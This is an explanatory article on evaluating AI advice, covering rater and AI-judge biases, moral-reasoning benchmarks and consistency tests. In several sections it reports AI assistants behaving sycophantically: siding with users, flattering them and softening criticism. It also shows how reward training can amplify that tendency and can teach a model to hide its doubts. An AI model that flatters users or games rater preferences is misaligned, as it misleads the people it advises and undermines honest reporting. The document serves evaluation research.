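| The person who asked | Whether the advice is clear, feels respectful and is something they mean to follow | Whether it is right |
| A reader imagining the problem | How the advice comes across to someone with nothing at stake | Whether it suits the real person's circumstances |
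| An expert | Mistakes and omissions in the expert's own field | Anything that depends on facts missing from the file |
| An AI judge | Whether thousands of answers contain the points on a list | Whether it is the right list, or mistakes the judge would make too |

Whether advice sounds right to people depends partly on what they already believe. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found health advice more credible when it was intuitive, especially when the risk was high. Intuitiveness mattered more than whether the advice supposedly came from a nurse or an AI. Lay raters will therefore tend to mark down advice that is sound but surprising.

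### Chatbots against a newspaper columnist

The best-known comparisons of AI and human moral advice use "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 20 letters from the column that were too recent to have been in its training data. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example of style and adjusted the prompt until the answers were similar in length, averaging 323 words for GPT-4 and 343 for Appiah. Raters didn't know who had written each answer. Some scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers to a letter and picked the more useful one.

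*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports results that exclude hurried responses. The usefulness scores did not differ significantly. When people had to choose, online participants (100 in total, divided between the two tasks) picked GPT-4's answer 59.6% of the time, Wharton business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant.

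Only 11 of the experts made these choices, on ten letters each. Their result is consistent with experts choosing the AI's answer from about a third to three quarters of the time, so it is weak evidence that experts find the two answers equally good.

Terwiesch and Meincke measured perceived usefulness because most ethical dilemmas have no unique best solution. In their view, the person facing the dilemma should judge the advice. They couldn't reach the anonymous letter-writers, so they asked raters to imagine being them. But some answers to a dilemma can still be bad even when no single answer is best, and readers may not notice their flaws.

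For example, one letter came from a man who had never told his spouse about a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. The only reason he gave was that his family had advised secrecy. GPT-4's reply favoured telling the spouse, but suggested that he might have kept quiet because he wanted to be loved for himself. It also assured him that his spouse's love was "based on who you are as a person", which it had no basis for saying. A reader imagining himself as the husband could easily enjoy the suggested motive and the reassurance, and not notice that the reply gave no advice on how or when to tell the spouse.

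Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Meincke and colleagues accept that their raters judged the substance and delivery of the advice together.

A further experiment, with 642 people, tested whether labelling the answers by author changed which one people chose. People who saw both answers without labels chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, while those who saw the same answers with truthful labels chose it 46.8% of the time, so the labels account for the 7-point difference. Another group saw only the letters, without the answers, and preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Reading the answers may have won some people over, but this group was also asked a different question. They said whose advice they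 wanted, while the other groups said which text was more useful.

On four of the letters, people who had read the labelled answers chose the AI less often than people who hadn't. One of these letters asked whether people can reserve a spot on the beach by leaving their things there. Appiah had told the four letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of a few cases, but it suggests that smooth writing doesn't always make up for the lack of a clear recommendation.

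Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reported that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas in that comparison and saw no significant difference in nuance. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Appiah's columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

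Dillion's team measured perceived expertise, as their paper's title says. The raters had no answer key, so their ratings of "correct" don't measure accuracy. Maier, a researcher whose own study found biases and inconsistencies in language models' moral advice, told PsyPost that such ratings don't mean the advice "is actually more sound".

Style may explain part of the difference. In an earlier experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than undergraduates' (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's higher ratings to its style.

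### Chatbots against a crowd

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with human advice that other readers had already approved. The researchers took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. For each request, they kept the top-voted comment and another highly rated one, then added replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. 161 raters each judged the four unlabeled answers to two requests. The raters ranked both models' replies above the top-voted comment and scored them higher on effectiveness, clarity, support and fit with the person's situation.

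The paper calls these raters experts but says they may not technically be experts. They were online workers who reported jobs such as teacher, therapist, personal trainer or recruiter. Many probably give advice every day, but the researchers didn't check whether their advice was good.

Raters also ranked the answers by long-term benefit, imagining that the person followed each one for a few months, and the models' lead grew. This ranking is a forecast, since nobody tracked the people who had asked for help. The larger lead does show that the wording of the question affects the ranking, as it did when people imagined wanting to reason for themselves.

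The answers also differed in length. On the 25 requests in a second study, the top-voted comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. A language model then edited both kinds of answer, and 49 new raters ranked the results. The human comments ranked first of four after the model found and filled gaps in them, which lengthened them to 317 words. They ranked last when the model instead followed suggestions from the earlier raters, which left them at about 120 words. This resembles the game in which people overvalued advisers who wrote more, but the edits also changed the content. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the long comments fell to third place when raters considered long-term benefit.

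GPT-5 was the stronger model on standard benchmarks, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher on most items. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't automatically produce better advice. A preference for GPT-4o's manner would explain the ratings equally well. When GPT-5 came out, many users asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, citing its tone and personality.

### Advice that takes the user's side

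People are especially poor judges of advice about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford experiments that compared people's opinions of overly agreeable advice with its effects on them.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided the writer was wrong in every post. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

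In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half to a version instructed to disapprove.

| Outcome | Agreeable version compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 10% lower |
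| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |

If an evaluator had collected only the last four measures, the agreeable version would have looked like the better adviser.

The comparison has a weakness, because the other version was more hostile than a good adviser would be. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). Participants may have preferred the flattering version mainly because they disliked being scolded, and they might have rated a balanced adviser just as highly. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral answers as approval.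 No one checked who had been at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined being one of the Reddit writers whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either backed them or disagreed. As before, people gave higher ratings to the answer that backed them and were less willing to make amends after reading it. When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read an answer that backed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose answer disagreed.

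One of the experiments also varied whether the answer was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. People rated answers labeled as human higher for quality and trust, but the label made no significant difference to how much the answers changed their view of the conflict. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that people resisted the advice.

### How training copies raters' mistakes

Averaging many ratings doesn't remove the mistakes that raters share. Training copies those mistakes, and it can make them much larger.

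Suppose raters compare two answers to the sister's question. One tells her she is right to lend the whole £6,000, and the other warns that the loan could leave her short of rent. Raters pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time. Under the usual formula for a reward model, the agreeable answer then scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405 points, higher than the other.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version of this method, with only these two answers available, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

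e^(lead / β).

If β is 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58. An assistant that originally gave each answer half the time would now give the agreeable one 98% of the time. The raters were fairly evenly split, but users would hardly ever see the warning about the rent. Real training involves many more answers and other sources of reward, so the numbers will differ, but a small shared preference among raters can still make an assistant strongly favor one kind of answer.

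The developer might not notice, because the new version would also score better with similar raters. Flawed ratings used in training affect everyone who uses the assistant, not just the people who would be misled by an evaluation's results. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, although they didn't train a model to test this.

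### AI judges

Human ratings take time and money, so developers and researchers often have a language model rate the answers instead. In pairwise grading, the AI judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Some judges favour an answer because of its position, so researchers present each pair in both orders and average the results. Pairwise grading can pick up small differences, but a win doesn't show that the answer is good. If two assistants both wrongly told a sister to lend the rent money, the judge would still pick one answer as better.

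In rubric grading, someone writes a list of weighted criteria and the judge decides which ones an answer meets. A rubric for the loan might give 4 points for keeping the rent safe, 3 for taking her savings into account, 2 for suggesting written terms and 1 for a kind tone. "Lend him £2,000 and put it in writing" would get 6 points. A thoughtful, kind page-long answer that discusses her savings but recommends lending all £6,000 would get 4. If whoever wrote the rubric forgot about the rent, the longer answer would score higher, by 4 points to 2. Choosing the criteria is even harder for moral questions.

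An AI judge can be reliable for some distinctions but not others. Cheng's team used GPT-4o to mark whether models' answers endorsed what the user had done. Their preprint reports that it agreed well with people on whether an answer clearly approved or disapproved, but not on whether a less explicit answer was implicit approval or neutral. The main results therefore leave out the less explicit answers, and for general requests for advice they count only 885 of the 3,027 answers from a typical model. The conclusion held when the researchers counted the rest in various ways, but a developer who needed to detect implicit approval couldn't rely on this judge.

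#### Marking down "I'm not sure"

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether phrases such as "I'm not sure" affect AI judges that should be marking only correctness. The researchers took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, added expressions of certainty or doubt without changing the facts, and gave them to five AI judges along with the reference answers.

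The smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, but only 48% when the same answers expressed doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B fell from 95% to 92%. Most of the AI judges also marked down expressions of certainty, but less severely. Human judges showed no such bias against expressions of doubt or certainty.

The researchers also had the judges choose between a right answer and a wrong one. In one pair, the right answer was "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53", while the wrong one gave 51 "with a high degree of certainty". In a separate test, they added expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers, and over 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model's answers.

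The judges' task was to mark correctness, and "53" is a correct answer to "What is the next prime number after 50?" with or without a hedge. Disliking the hedge can still be reasonable, because an adviser who is unsure of that answer is a worse adviser. But if a developer trained an assistant with a judge like Llama-3-8B, the assistant would learn to hide its doubts, which proper scoring rules are meant to prevent. It is safer to remove the hedge before the judge marks the claim, and to score the stated confidence separately.

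The models used as judges in that study are now at least two years old. The effect was smaller in larger models, so current judges may do better. Evaluators can test this by running the same pairs through the model they plan to use.

#### Other biases and how to measure them

The same paper cites earlier evidence that AI judges may prefer their own answers and favour visually appealing text. A judge might prefer its own answers because they are better, so the evaluator needs human experts to compare the same pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. If the judge picks its own model's answers 65% of the time and the experts pick them 50% of the time, the judge's excess preference is 15 percentage points. Using a judge from another developer should reduce the problem, but the judge and the model it rates may still misread clause 9 of the loan contract in the same way.

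AI judges may also favour longer answers, because developers train many of them on human preferences, and people often favour longer answers. One test is to pad an answer by restating its points in other words, then have the judge mark both versions. The advice is the same in both, so if the padded version gets a higher mark, the judge is rewarding length.

Researchers usually check an AI judge by correlating its ratings with people's, but a high correlation can hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models and 940 people rated how moral or immoral 60 situations were. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.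 A judge like that could still rank answers sensibly, but an evaluator shouldn't use its scores to decide whether an answer meets a fixed standard.

### Better ratings and what they cost

Hiding the source and matching the length of the answers keeps raters from preferring one because of who wrote it or how long it is. But the Wharton study had GPT-4 write like a newspaper columnist, and chatbots don't usually answer requests for advice that way. Matching lengths can also make advice worse, such as when the longer reply has to drop a question about the sister's savings. An evaluator can get around this by testing the assistant's natural answers as well as the matched ones, but that doubles the number of ratings.

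Even without labels, raters may recognise an AI's style. Kumar and colleagues found that raters judged the models' replies to be AI-written far more often than the human comments, although they also suspected about one in five of the human comments. Researchers should therefore ask raters at the end which answers they thought came from an AI, and check whether they gave those answers higher or lower marks.

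Raters also need the facts of the case. For the loan, an evaluator could give them the sister's budget, the contract and a note of her partner's views, including things she didn't tell the assistant. Raters would then notice if a sensible-sounding plan would leave her short of rent. They should also see what she typed, so that they blame the assistant only for missing what it could have known or asked about.

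Experts are better at using such a file, but they are expensive. Terwiesch and Meincke offered each expert $250 and each online participant $15. Each person made ten choices, so that comes to $25 per choice for experts and $1.50 for online participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55.5% at the usual 5% significance level, they would have needed about 650 independent expert choices, costing about $16,000. Choices by the same expert aren't fully independent, so the real cost would be higher. It makes sense to use experts for questions only they can answer, such as whether the advice contains a mistake, and to ask the people who receive the advice whether it was clear.

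A single score for "How good was this advice?" mixes up separate questions, so raters should be asked separately whether the advice is correct, whether it is useful and whether they would follow it. An answer such as "It depends on your finances" can be correct but useless. A rater might also find advice correct and useful but still not follow it because she can't bear to disappoint her brother.

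A rater who likes a reply may score it higher on every question, even when the questions ask about different qualities. When friends advised each other, for instance, recipients' ratings of politeness and content were closely correlated. Having different people answer each question prevents one person's general impression from affecting all the scores, but it takes three times as many raters. The question about correctness should allow "I can't tell" as an answer, so that lay raters don't have to guess.

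To find out which raters they can trust, evaluators can plant well-written wrong answers. They pair each one with a right answer twice, once with both worded plainly and once with the right answer worded hesitantly and the wrong one confidently. If a group of raters picks the right answer in 85% of the plain pairs but only 55% of the others, the change in wording has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, and their preferences are a poor basis for training. The test works equally well for people and AI judges.

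Evaluators have to be certain that the planted answers they write are wrong. That is easy for a repayment date but harder for a moral dilemma, where they have to stick to clear faults, such as inventing a fact or ignoring the partner whose money is at risk. If the faults are too obvious, every rater will pass. Evaluators should also tell human raters afterwards which answers were false, in case they were planning to use them.

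The most direct check is whether highly rated advice helps people more, and the game experiments provide a model for it. An evaluator could give each of 50 pieces of advice to 40 people chosen at random, then compare its average rating with how much better those people did, on average, than a group that got no advice. This would take 2,000 people plus the comparison group. Each subject would need a separate study, because raters who can recognise good advice about a game may be unable to recognise good advice about loans. Games also produce a score within minutes, while financial advice can take much longer to show results, so an evaluator might start with financial advice that pays off within days, such as how to ask a bank to refund a fee.

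## Scoring moral advice without an agreed answer

Moral advice can't be checked against an outcome, such as whether a fee was refunded. An evaluator can still grade the reasons an assistant gives, or change details that shouldn't affect its verdict and see whether the verdict changes. These methods catch real faults, but bad advice can still pass both.

### Marking the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own rubric. Experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, which have 20 to 49 criteria each and 23,018 in total, and another expert reviewed each one. In about 59% of the dilemmas a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act by itself. Each criterion has a weight from −3 ("critically detrimental") to +3 ("critically important") and belongs to one of five dimensions.

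| Dimension | What its criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Whether the answer raises the relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% |
| Clear process | Whether the reasoning is systematic and well supported | 13% |
| Logical process | Whether the answer explains how the considerations weigh against each other | 24% |
| Helpful outcome | Whether it clarifies the options and what they would lead to | 16% |
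| Harmless outcome | Whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice | 8% |

An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and an answer that does the opposite should score 0. The score is therefore the share of the total weight on which the answer does the right thing. (The formula in the paper doesn't produce this range, so the example below follows the description.)

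Suppose an assistant tells the sister: "Lend him £2,000, because you could lose that much and still pay the rent. Talk to your partner first, since the savings are theirs too, and put the terms in writing." A real rubric would have at least 20 criteria, but ten are enough to show how the marking works. The last column shows the marks for the thoughtful page-long reply that ends by recommending the full £6,000. An answer earns the points for a negative criterion by not meeting it.

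| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Short answer | Page-long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the conflict between helping her brother and protecting her household | Identifying | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notes that her partner depends on the savings too | Identifying | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes that her brother could lose his van and his work | Identifying | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a reason for the amount it recommends | Clear process | +2 | 2 | 2 |
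| Weighs her brother's need against the risk to the rent | Logical process | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Considers what an unpaid loan would do to their relationship | Logical process | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | Helpful outcome | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests a practical next step | Helpful outcome | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claims that one choice is right for everyone in her position | Harmless outcome | −3 | 3 | 3 |
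| Recommends lending money she needs for the rent | Harmless outcome | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 25 | | | 15 | 22 |

The short answer scores 60 out of 100, and the page-long answer, which would put her rent at risk, scores 88. A blank page would score 24 because it contains nothing harmful. The page-long answer loses only 12 points for its one serious mistake and makes up for them by discussing more considerations. An evaluator could instead fail any answer that makes such a mistake, whatever else it contains.

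The researchers designed most rubrics to be neutral about the verdict. To check this, they had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant. This neutrality is desirable as long as both conclusions are defensible.

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a score corrected for length. This is the model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by its average response length in characters. If the page-long answer has 2,500 characters, its score falls from 88 to 35. But the short answer has about 165 characters, so its score would rise from 60 to over 360, far above the uncorrected maximum of 100. The correction was designed for long texts and would mostly reward brevity in short advice.

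The main results also come from grading the models' thinking traces, not the advice that users see. These traces are the notes a model writes before its final answer or, for some companies' models, a summary of those notes. Across 14 models, the scores for traces and final answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the length correction and 0.21 without it, neither statistically significant. Anyone using the method to assess advice should grade the final answers.

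In the traces, the models did the right thing on 81% of the harmlessness criteria but only 48% of the logical process criteria. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a model can avoid harmful advice by recommending nothing. The models' scores had almost no correlation with how much users liked them or with their results in mathematics and coding.

### Knowing the considerations and choosing among them

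Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. Any open-ended answer leaves things out, so an omission doesn't show that the model was unaware of the point. The experts' own essays scored 0.53 and 0.55, which supports this. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the rubric.

Three leading models wrote rubrics for a sample of 100 dilemmas. Their rubrics covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human rubrics, weighted by importance. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72. Rubrics by four much smaller models covered nearly as much (81% to 86%), although those models' open-ended answers had scored only 53 to 58.

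Zhu and Lazar also criticized the rubrics written by humans. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria it checked as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Broadening the criteria was almost certain to raise scores. If an evaluator changes "Notes that her brother could lose his van and his work" to "Considers what refusing would mean for her brother", every answer that met the old criterion will meet the new one, and so will some that didn't. The 18.4-point rise shows how much of the models' shortfall came from narrow wording, but not that their answers were good. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than three points below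 the best model. It is more likely that the test has become too easy to tell the models apart than that Gemma reasons about morality almost as well as models many times its size.

The rubric-writing result is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but an adviser also has to choose among them. If the sister has until five o'clock to answer her brother, a list of 25 considerations that puts the rent nineteenth is bad advice, even if every item is relevant. Zhu and Lazar agree that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation is reasonable and follows from the analysis. They also report that considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human ones by more than two to one. This suggests the models are knowledgeable, but the sister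 would find it hard to use advice that included every consideration.

An evaluator could test whether an assistant chooses the most important considerations by limiting answers to 100 words. Before seeing any answers, experts would rank the considerations by how much each should affect the decision. The evaluator would then check whether the answer covered the top few and whether its conclusion followed from them.

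Users' messages also contain irrelevant details. The sister may spend a paragraph on her brother's ex-wife and mention her partner only in passing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for using scenarios that already highlight the moral features. It scores models on identifying those features, weighting them, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models did better than non-experts on tidy cases, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant ones. Lazar is an author of both this study and the more optimistic one. The two are compatible, because a model can identify what matters in a neatly written dilemma and still miss it in a rambling message.

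### Changing what shouldn't matter

Another way to test moral advice is to ask the same question in different ways. If the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the answers is unjustified, and the evaluator doesn't have to know which.

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants who read one of these answers tended to shift their own judgement towards it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most believed they would have made the same judgement without it. Each participant saw only one answer, so none could notice the inconsistency.

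Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found more systematic faults in later models. When a dilemma offered a choice between acting and doing nothing, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so phrasing the question the opposite way could reverse their advice. Suppose an assistant answers "no" to "Should I lend him the money?" 70% of the time, and "no" to "Should I refuse to lend him the money?" 60% of the time. It recommends refusing in 70% of cases with the first wording and 40% with the second. An evaluator who used only one wording would mistake some of this bias towards "no" for a moral view.

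#### Unpleasant stories and neutral ones

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short emotional stories or pictures to moral questions. The stories could be pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In dilemmas without a clear answer, the stories changed a model's probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

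On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, 30 points less likely to choose the moral action than it was with no story. But the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most 9 points for any model, so most of that drop came from adding a story of any kind. Emotion had a clearer effect when models judged other people's behaviour. An unpleasant story made Gemma 3 4B 53 points more likely than a neutral one to call an everyday action wrong.

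Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made the problem worse for some of them. Letting one small model reason before answering didn't help much either. Its notes included speculation that a dirty roommate in the story might have put the user in a bad mood.

These results may not apply to the strongest current assistants. Most of the models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the largest. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that more capable models were less susceptible, although emotional wording reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. Shaw and colleagues mostly measured choices between fixed options, and a small change in the probability of "A" might not alter a written recommendation. An evaluator could test advice directly by asking for it many times with and without the story and counting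 how often the recommendation changed. Answers also vary when the question stays the same, so the evaluator would need to measure that variation too.

#### Changes that should matter

An assistant that told everyone to lend their brother a third of what he asked for would pass any test that changed only irrelevant details. The evaluator therefore also has to change details that should affect the advice.

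| Change to the sister's message | Should the recommendation change? |
|---|---|
| She mentions that it has rained all morning | No |
| She asks "Should I refuse?" instead of "Should I lend it?" | No |
| She could lose £6,000 and still pay the rent | Yes, towards a larger loan |
| Her partner has said no | Yes, towards a smaller loan or none |
| Her brother has never repaid anyone | Yes, towards a smaller loan or none |

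To distinguish good advice from bad, the score can be the percentage of relevant changes after which the recommendation moves in the right direction, minus the percentage of irrelevant changes after which it moves at all. If those figures are 70% and 20%, the score is 50 points. An assistant that always recommends the same share, such as a third, would score zero because its recommendation never moves.

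Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and that is a moral judgement too. Shaw and colleagues removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse a person from their usual duties. Relevance can be hard to judge in the loan example as well. To test for omission bias, an evaluator might say that the bank will send the £6,000 on Friday unless the sister cancels the transfer, so that doing nothing means lending. But if her brother is already counting on the money, cancelling the transfer is different from refusing the loan at the start. A change in the assistant's advice may therefore reflect a relevant difference that the evaluator missed.

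### Asking from both sides

An assistant can also change its verdict to suit whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (2025) is a set of tests for what it calls social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image too much. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes four forms of it: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side they are on. To test for the last form, the evaluator presents the same conflict from each party's point of view, and the assistant fails if it tells both people they are not at fault.

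In the loan example, the sister could ask, "Was it wrong of me to refuse my brother?" and her brother could ask, "Was it wrong of my sister to refuse me?" There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Answer to the sister | Answer to the brother | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It wasn't wrong | It wasn't wrong | Consistent |
| It was wrong | It was wrong | Consistent |
| It wasn't wrong | It was wrong | Sides with whoever asks |
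| It was wrong | It wasn't wrong | Sides against whoever asks |

Both questions are about the same action. If each person instead asked "Am I at fault?", an assistant could clear them both without contradicting itself, because the brother may be blameless for asking and the sister blameless for refusing. Both messages also need to contain the same facts. In real life the brother might leave out an old debt and the sister might leave out a promise, and a good adviser could reasonably give different verdicts on such different accounts.

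Some inconsistency will be random. An assistant that tossed a coin for every verdict would side with the person asking in 25% of pairs and against them in another 25%. The evaluator should therefore subtract the second rate from the first. An assistant that sides with the asker in 40% of pairs and against them in 10% leans towards the asker by 30 percentage points.

The evaluator can use this test without deciding who is right, which makes it one of the most useful for moral advice. For the same reason, an assistant could pass by telling both of them that a sister must always lend her brother whatever he asks for. The test also measures only the version of the assistant the evaluator used. Developers often tune their consumer apps to be warm and supportive, so the evaluator should test the app as well as the version they supply to programmers.

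### Good answers and good judgement

An assistant may do well on all these tests without being morally competent. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue that producing acceptable answers doesn't establish competence, because a competent system would give appropriate answers for the reasons that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls their worry a "facsimile problem", in which a model copies the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

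UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, presents the argument as explained by one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. Models have been trained on most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar case may come from memory. May and his co-authors recommend new cases designed to prevent guessing, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also recommend varying the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Tests should, in their view, vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

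For a common question, a user can reasonably want good advice without caring where it comes from. But people also bring assistants problems that no evaluator has tested, and Haas and colleagues argue that competence would be the best evidence that good performance will carry over to those problems. If an assistant recommends protecting the rent only because most articles about lending to relatives do, it may miss an unusual case in which the rent is safe and the brother's life is in danger.

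*Position* (2026) reports a finding by Snoswell and colleagues that evaluations of models' justifications usually look for surface faults or ask for subjective ratings, and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. An evaluator can partly test this by changing the assistant's stated reason. Suppose the assistant advises against the full loan "because your partner hasn't agreed to it". The evaluator asks again, this time saying that the partner has agreed. If the assistant gives the same advice just as firmly, the partner's agreement probably had little effect on it. The assistant may have had another good but unstated reason, such as the size of the possible loss, so the evaluator should first ask for all of its main reasons and then change them one at a time.

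Seth Lazar, the philosopher behind several of these studies, is more optimistic about current models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he suggests that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He also separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. For an adviser, acting on reasons includes telling people things they don't want to hear. A model could write an excellent rubric about the loan, see that the sister had broken a promise, and still assure her that she had done nothing wrong. The rubric would show what the model understood, and the two-sided test could detect that it was flattering her.

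#### Questionnaires about values

It would take much less work to give a model a moral questionnaire and predict its advice from the answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 17 models. The researchers gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which was designed for people and measures how much someone values care, fairness, loyalty to their group, authority and purity. They also asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o labelled which action each piece of advice favoured, and its labels matched those of human judges in 88% of a sample of 100.

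Models that scored high on a value in the questionnaire, such as loyalty, did not reliably advise it more often than other models did. For all five values, the correlation between the models' ranking by questionnaire score and their ranking by advice was negative or weakly positive. The questionnaire answers were also unstable. Reversing the order of the answer options changed between 28% and 60% of them, depending on the model.

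The correlations were weak partly because the models gave similar advice. Each model backed authority in 23% to 34% of the dilemmas, for example, which leaves few differences for a questionnaire to predict. Some of the dilemmas were also odd measures of the values. Advice to confront a friend about her body odour counted as support for purity, although someone could give it out of concern for her. The study is still a good reason not to use the questionnaire as a shortcut. A better way to learn how an assistant advises people about loyalty is to give it many loyalty problems and read its advice.

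### When to give a verdict

Thoughtful people disagree about what a sister owes an adult brother. An assistant can pick a side or set out the options, and either can be a mistake.

The instructions for *MoReBench* let its experts reward an adviser for explaining the trade-offs between several valid options. They also let the experts require a definite answer when an AI system had to act by itself, or when all reasonable arguments led to the same conclusion. The rubric that the paper prints in full, about a climbing team with a sick member, gives 3 points for a clear conclusion and takes away 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. An adviser can gain the points and avoid the penalty by saying "Given what you've told me, turn back", which is a clear conclusion about this team and doesn't claim to apply to every expedition.

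An evaluator could measure disagreement about a case, such as the sister's, by asking a panel of, say, 20 people with different moral outlooks which options they would accept. Each member can accept more than one.

| Option | Members who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Lend £6,000 without telling her partner | 1 |
| Lend £2,000 with her partner's agreement | 17 |
| Refuse, and help him look for other sources of money | 15 |

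The assistant should rule out the secret loan. If it lists that loan as one of three valid choices, it is using balance to avoid an unwelcome answer, and *ELEPHANT* treats such softened guidance as a form of sycophancy. Lending £2,000 and refusing are both defensible, so an assistant that calls either one the only decent choice overstates its case, though it may still recommend one. If the sister has an hour to decide and has asked what to do, she needs a recommendation, perhaps with a sentence on what would justify the other choice. The considerations on each side may help her more if she has a month and wants to work out what kind of sister to be.

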